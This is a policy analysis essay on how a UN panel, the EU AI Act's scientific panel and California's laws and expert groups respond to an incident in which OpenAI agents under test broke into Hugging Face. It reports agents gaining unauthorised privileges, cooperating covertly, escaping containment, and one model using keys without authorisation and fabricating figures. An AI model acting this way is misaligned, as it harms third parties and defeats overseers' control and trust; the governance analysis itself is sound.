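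The panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by the AI-evaluation non-profit METR, and wider research. It had no power to inspect OpenAI's systems itself. Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders knew so little in late July that executives at other AI companies were demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was dodging journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating.

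OpenAI then engaged METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, METR said its review would be brief and limited to specific questions, not a comprehensive search for root causes. The best outside evidence therefore came from evaluators OpenAI had invited. The panel's brief thus depended on developers' goodwill, and the panel had complained in July that assurance of safety largely does as well.

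This evidence is strong enough to show that AI agents can break into a real company, because a single case is sufficient and Hugging Face, as the victim, could confirm the breach without relying on OpenAI's word.

The frequency of this behaviour is much less certain. Days before the brief, OpenAI published six more cases of misaligned behaviour, but it warned that they did not show how often misalignment occurs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Seven cases would be much more alarming in a thousand runs than in ten million. Anthropic and Meta had also reported that their models hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

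The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an OpenAI test of their skill at cyber attacks, and some of their tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Most AI office assistants will never face such a test, but one of OpenAI's six further cases began with an ordinary request for earnings figures. The model used access keys without authorisation, failed to find the figures and made them up.

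The incident alone is not enough to support the panel's explanation that training can give agents goals of their own. To test it, researchers would have to compare agents that differ only in how a company trained them, so the panel has to rely on wider research for this part of its argument. The panel had reached a similar view before OpenAI disclosed the breach. According to Rudaw, it wrote in its July report that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The breach bore out that warning, but the panel's earlier view may also have made it quicker to see misalignment where others saw poor security.

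One incident can therefore support a limited version of the panel's conclusion. It shows that rules requiring checks only on models before release leave a gap, because the danger here depended on many agents, a poorly secured environment and a test that was already running. But one incident isn't enough to establish how large the gap is, or how much of a regulator's staff and money should move from models to agents.

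### Misaligned agents or a careless company

Tucker and colleagues object to the panel's choice of case. They argue that the panel, by picking an incident with agents and reading it as a loss of control, presented a familiar failure of secure design and oversight as a new kind of danger. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules.

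OpenAI's conduct gives them some support. According to the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, the company learned from a service outage on 4 July that agents had gained administrative privileges on an internal system. It revoked the privileges, patched the system and continued training. The attack on Hugging Face then followed.

They also think the panel reads too much into what the agents wrote. The panel says that words such as "cheat" and "seek" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but it also says that some agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward in order to benefit the group. That claim goes beyond the evidence, because what an agent writes is an unreliable guide to why it acted. But the panel's main point doesn't depend on that claim. Agents that consistently work towards something their developers didn't want are misaligned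 by the panel's definition, whoever is to blame.

The critics prefer corporate liability as a remedy. The panel discusses it, but thinks that courts would struggle to establish causation, define reasonable care, and deal with losses too large for one firm to cover. To decide whether a company took reasonable care with its agents, a court would also need much of the technical analysis that the critics find distracting. Even so, the panel would give a regulator a threat model that lists training methods and agents' behaviour, while the critics' model would list companies' incentives and security practices.

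### A warning against apocalyptic language

On the day the brief came out, several panel members warned against frightening people. AFP had asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Panel member Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Ressa said the truth was more nuanced than either killer robots or no problem. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and added that "someone else can also shout very loudly".

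Barral's employer has an interest in a calmer debate, but Bengio has spent years warning about loss of control, so commercial interest can't explain his caution. The remarks also fit the brief, which gives no odds of disaster, though they fit the press release less well. Ministers could quote "unravelling" to support taking action, or the panel members' remarks on fear to justify not acting.

### Who responded, and to what

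Governments and companies had been reacting to the incident for two months before the panel reported on it:

| Date in 2026 | Response | Could the brief have prompted it? |
|---|---|---|
| July | Two bills in the US Congress | No |
| August | OpenAI strengthens monitoring and security; Alabama opens an investigation | No |
| September, before the brief | Heads of AI companies call for slower development | No |
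| 20 September | US and Chinese officials pledge further talks on AI safety | No |
| 21 September | 22 leaders call for control of frontier AI | Very unlikely |
| 21 September | The UN Secretary-General supports the brief | Yes |
| 9–10 November | Paris call on AI safety and security | Possibly |

The bills came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, whose sponsors cited the incident, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Its sponsors were therefore concerned with stopping a running system two months before the panel included that in its definition. The FRONTIER Act, which includes audits and incident reporting, built on a draft from June, so the incident was not its only origin. The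 Alabama investigation appears in a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

The declaration led by Finland and Norway launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), though news agencies described it as the work of 22 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 21 countries had joined by the next day. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reported that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories and that the text is not binding.

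*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to AI systems that had recently gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, but doesn't mention the panel or its brief. The brief was published the same day, so the more than 20 leaders' offices could hardly have agreed the text in response to it unless they had seen it in advance. The signatories also kept the older framing, asking for mandatory testing before deployment and for an international institution that would convene states when AI crosses "capability thresholds". Their request for shared reporting of serious incidents is closer to the brief, but the FRONTIER Act had already included incident reporting.

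Secretary-General António Guterres responded to the brief with a statement of support and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage further, according to dpa-AFX. But he had nominated the panel's members, so his support doesn't show that the brief persuaded a government. Two days later the Security Council met on AI and international security, and Bengio attended. Hindustan Times had reported on the day of the brief that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to address the council, so the meeting was not a reaction to the panel.

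The American government had opposed the panel from the start and did not need the brief to form its view. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the UN that week that the government would not relieve AI companies of liability. The United States and China had both rejected calls to slow AI development, according to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*.

In November France issued its own appeal, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The version in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) describes frontier models as crossing borders in their "development, deployment and impact". This is compatible with the panel's warning about failures that spread between countries, but someone could have written it just from following the news since July.

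If a regulator revised a rule or risk list that autumn, the timing also couldn't show whether the incident, the companies' own warnings or the brief had influenced it, because its officials would have had all three. Stronger evidence of the brief's influence would be a regulator citing it or adopting something that the incident alone did not suggest, such as the panel's definition of loss of control. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, instead said in October that the AI Act was sufficient.

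The two months before the brief offer a rough comparison, because governments knew about the incident but did not yet have the panel's interpretation of it. They produced bills and an investigation in that time, which suggests that the incident itself prompted most of their response. However, a brief may take longer than a break-in to have an effect. The panel writes its briefs to inform the Global Dialogue, which next meets in May 2027.

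## Expert findings with a route into law: the European Union and California

No government had to answer the UN panel's brief on the OpenAI incident. In the European Union, officials must decide within two weeks whether to act on a formal warning about an AI model from a panel of scientists. California has no permanent panel of this kind, but its governor has twice asked experts to recommend AI rules. The state's main AI safety law also requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year.

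### Where the AI Act looks for danger

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it judged risk by how people use AI. The drafters sorted uses into tiers, banning a few practices, such as social scoring, and placing heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. Companies that offer chatbots mainly have to tell people they are dealing with a machine, and most other uses carry no new duties.

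A model that could do all of these things had no obvious tier. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, negotiators added rules for general-purpose models, with stricter duties for those that pose "systemic risk". Developers of the latter must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission's list of risks includes cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

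Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The developer can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria that include how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use.

The Act therefore classifies risk by two criteria, the use of a system and the capability of a model. AI agents fit neither very well, because they often have no single use and the danger they pose depends partly on their permissions. Still, the designation criteria would let officials act on part of the UN panel's argument about agents without a new law.

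### Sixty experts

Article 68 of the Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the rules for the panel. The Commission chooses up to 60 experts through an open call, for renewable two-year terms. Each EU country, along with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, should have one to three experts on the panel if it has suitable applicants. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries.

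Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that national governments had to approve the regulation and used this power to get the quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have someone ready for the job. He wanted the Commission to look for people who had tested advanced models outside the leading companies.

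The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026. According to its published list, 49 of the 60 members come from the quota countries, one more than the minimum. The Commission therefore used almost all its freedom to recruit elsewhere. Its choices included two Americans, two Britons and Yoshua Bengio, who also has a role in both international assessments.

While they serve, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publish their interests. These rules are stricter than those of the UN panel, which has members from large technology firms. However, the regulation sets no waiting period before a member can take a job with a company the panel has assessed.

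The panel also depends on the officials it is supposed to warn. The AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. The Commission also pays members for tasks the AI Office has requested, but the regulation provides no fee for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

### A qualified alert, step by step

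A qualified alert is a formal warning about a particular general-purpose model. *Article 90* of the Act gives two grounds for sending one. The panel must have reason to suspect that the model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. The implementing regulation adds most of the procedure:

1. Panel members can start work on an alert without waiting for a request. If they need documents from a company, a member leading a task can ask the AI Office to obtain them, with the support of a third of the panel. The Office can refuse, but must give its reasons.
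2. At least a simple majority of the members, 31 out of 60, must agree to send the alert.
3. The alert must identify a contact at the company, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.
4. The AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide within two weeks whether to take measures. It can ask for more information, in which case the two weeks run from the date it receives a complete alert.
5. If the Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may then demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the company to reduce the risk, and in a serious case to withdraw the model. Three panel members advise on the measures. If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

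The majority rule avoids the problem that affected the IPCC's sea-level estimates, because up to 29 members can disagree without stopping a warning. The process is weakest at the last step, where the AI Office has to make a decision but the regulation does not require it to explain why it has closed an alert. The regulation does require reasons in two less important procedures, when the Office refuses to obtain documents for the panel or turns down a national authority's request for the panel's help.

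### An alert about a model below the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, 40% of the threshold, and sells it as an agent that manages businesses' cloud servers. Researchers discover that groups of these agents sometimes take over servers they have no permission to use. The company has no systemic-risk duties, because its training run was too small.

Thirty-one members of the panel vote on 1 March to send an alert. They argue that the agents threaten businesses across the EU and that the model is as capable as others above the threshold. On 12 March the AI Office asks for more test results, which the panel supplies on 1 April. The Office then has until 15 April to decide, so a decision with a two-week limit can take more than six weeks.

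If the Office acts, obtains the company's documents and agrees with the panel, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk despite its small training run. The company would then have to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

That would be a success for the panel, but it would affect only one model. A competitor's agent trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations would need a separate alert. The Commission could instead lower the threshold to 2 × 10²⁴, since the Act lets it change the number unless the European Parliament or the member states object. This would cover both agents and every other general-purpose model above the new threshold, including those with no access to tools. But the threshold would still be based on the amount of training, even though the danger in this example came from what the agents could access.

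Legislators would have to amend the Act to replace the threshold with a rule about agents' permissions. The text adopted in 2024 requires a general evaluation by August 2029 and every four years after that. This evaluation is not linked to any scientific panel's report, unlike the review of the 2°C climate target.

Legislators don't have to wait for an evaluation. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 gave companies more time to comply with the high-risk rules but left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. They also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. In January the Commission had opened an investigation into such images from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The EU can evidently add a risk to its list within months, without an alert from the panel, when a scandal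 creates enough pressure.

### The panel's first months

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that an association of small technology firms complained that Europe's response to the break-in had been "silence". The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, and in some of them it asked developers about security and outside testing (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

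The panel became involved on 9 October, when the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held a special meeting with its members about loss of control. The members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, and explain whether it affected the EU and what they had changed since. Further questions about the incidents followed on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

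The Commission had announced no qualified alert by early December. The panel may still have sent one, because the regulation's publication rule covers "opinions or recommendations" and doesn't mention alerts. But it had little reason to send one about these incidents. An alert can prompt the AI Office to investigate, and the Office was already asking questions that panel members had helped to write. In its first months, the panel seems to have had more influence as an adviser than it could have had by sending alerts.

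The incidents also exposed a limit in that power. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers think it doesn't cover these incidents, as Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official argues that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Herbosch (2026), a member of the panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, written with Hannes Bastians, that OpenAI had to report the July incident but that future incidents might fall outside the requirement.

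If the narrow reading of the Act is right, the panel might not be able to issue a valid alert about an unreleased model, such as one of the two behind the break-in, until the model had escaped or gone on sale.

### A veto and an expert report

California's legislators passed their first broad AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. In his veto message, Newsom instead objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost rather than by where people used them, and argued that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

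Newsom then turned to a group of academics led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. In June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which favoured more disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting and independent risk assessment. They accepted training compute as a useful measure but advised combining it with others. Anthropic summed up their approach as "trust but verify", according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, a new bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047.

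The table compares the two bills with the recommendations of a second expert group in November 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments | Meet safety standards set by the state |
| Independent audits | Every year | None | During training, development and deployment |
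| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No requirement | Developer must show it can, and the state may order it |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Within 48 hours |

The academics' report gave Wiener a reason to try again and a set of measures that Newsom could hardly reject, because he had asked for the advice. But SB 1047 had already included incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so the academics mostly helped to save the parts that industry disliked least. They had also supported independent assessment, but SB 53 left it out and so relied more on trusting companies than on verifying what they did.

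The threshold is the best test of whether the experts changed the original framing of the risks. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for concentrating on the largest models, and the academics had warned against relying on compute alone. SB 53 nevertheless kept the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It also reserved its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), so it is even more focused on the largest companies. If Newsom's stated objection had been decisive, he would have had reason to veto SB 53 as well, although a crude threshold does less damage in a law that mainly requires disclosure. The outcome better fits the view that, before the experts began work, he had already decided how much regulation he would accept.

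SB 53 goes further than the EU's rules in one respect. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law's drafters had recognised that a model can be dangerous before its release.

### An annual review of definitions

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider new evidence and scientific literature, and it reports to the legislature. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, and there was no sign of it in early December 2026.

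The annual review is much more frequent than the EU's general evaluation, but narrower in scope. The department can consider whether 10²⁶ is still the right number, or whether the law should define a frontier model differently. The law doesn't require it to reconsider what counts as a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident.

The department must also prefer definitions that outsiders can verify and that let a developer find out early, ideally before training, whether the law will apply to it. These criteria are sensible, but they favour the existing measure, training compute. A developer can calculate compute in advance but can't know what tools its customers will give an agent.

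The definition of an incident may need changing more urgently. According to the National Law Review, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its safety controls. That might apply to OpenAI's agents, but a regulator should not have to depend on it.

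### The second expert group

In September 2026, after OpenAI and others disclosed a series of escapes, Newsom ordered new safety proposals that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). That month he also signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent auditors and a public register of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Their sponsors had introduced both bills in 2025, so the escapes can't have prompted them, though they may have made the bills easier for Newsom to sign.

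Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on the new proposals as outside experts (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Nelson and Goldman had worked in the White House, and Reich had advised the federal government's AI Safety Institute. A state agency wrote the 85-page report, which Newsom presented in Washington on 18 November.

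UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that state officials could order a shutdown only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Afterwards, the state's emergency services office would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. This would make a regulator revisit its view of the risks, but only after an emergency.

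Other recommendations also go beyond SB 1047. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development, and that the state could limit the use of AI to design AI. The disclosure rule would still measure computation, but it would count the computation a company's AI uses inside the company as well as the computation used to train it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), the report also recommends extending disclosure to loss-of-control cases like the one at Hugging Face.

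If legislators adopted all this, California would make the largest kind of revision, because it would look for danger in how companies develop and run AI as well as in the models they release. Experts would have helped design the change, but the incidents seem to have created the demand for it. The academics supported independent assessment in June 2025, but the governor did not sign an auditing law until September 2026. Between those dates, AI agents attacked governments, banks and companies.

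The recommendations have no legal force. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### What a duty to respond would add

American transport law requires the Secretary of Transportation to respond to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make safety rules. The secretary has 90 days to reply in writing and must give reasons for rejecting any part of a recommendation.

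In the EU, a modest version would require the AI Office to publish its reasons when it closes a qualified alert, with trade secrets removed. A more ambitious version would let the panel send the Commission findings about the Act itself, for example that training compute no longer identifies the most dangerous systems. The Commission would then have six months to say whether it would change the threshold, propose an amendment or do neither. The panel can already put such a finding in an opinion, but nothing in the alert procedure requires the Commission to answer it.

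In California the duty would have added little in 2026, because Newsom had commissioned the second report and, as a likely presidential candidate, wanted attention for it. The duty would matter more in a year when the subject drew less attention, or when the findings were unwelcome. The legislature could require a public hearing on each of the Department of Technology's annual reports, and a written reply from the agencies concerned. It could also create a permanent panel, since both expert groups so far have depended on a governor to appoint them.

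Opponents can object that answering experts takes staff time away from inspecting companies, and that a regulator might put off urgent action until a panel had reported. The EU's procedure, by contrast, allows only two weeks, which is very little time to answer a difficult technical argument. Separate deadlines, such as two weeks to decide on urgent measures and three months to publish the reasons, would help with both problems.

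Lobbying is a more serious concern, especially for small panels. To stop an alert in the EU, a company would need 30 of the 60 members to withhold their support, which would be hard to arrange. A group of four, like California's, would be much easier to influence. Pressure can also be subtle. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluation non-profit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Zenner thinks the EU panel can include people with industry ties if enough of its members have none. Making members wait before taking jobs with AI companies would also help protect against industry influence.

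Another objection is that these panels are undemocratic, because nobody elected their members and a panel that can demand replies partly decides how officials spend their time. This objection is weak for an alert about one model, because legislators created the procedure, can abolish it, and leave the decision to the regulator. It is stronger when a panel questions the basis of a law. Deciding whether to worry more about job losses, discrimination or rogue agents involves values as well as evidence, and specialists may keep returning to the risks they study. The EU could limit the panel to one finding a year that questions the basis of a law, and require 40 members to support it instead of 31.

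A regulator could also meet the duty with an empty reply. If the wording were loose, Virkkunen's remark in October that the AI Act was sufficient might count as an answer to a finding that the Act directs regulators to look for danger in the wrong place. A better duty would require the regulator to address the panel's evidence and say what further evidence would change its mind.
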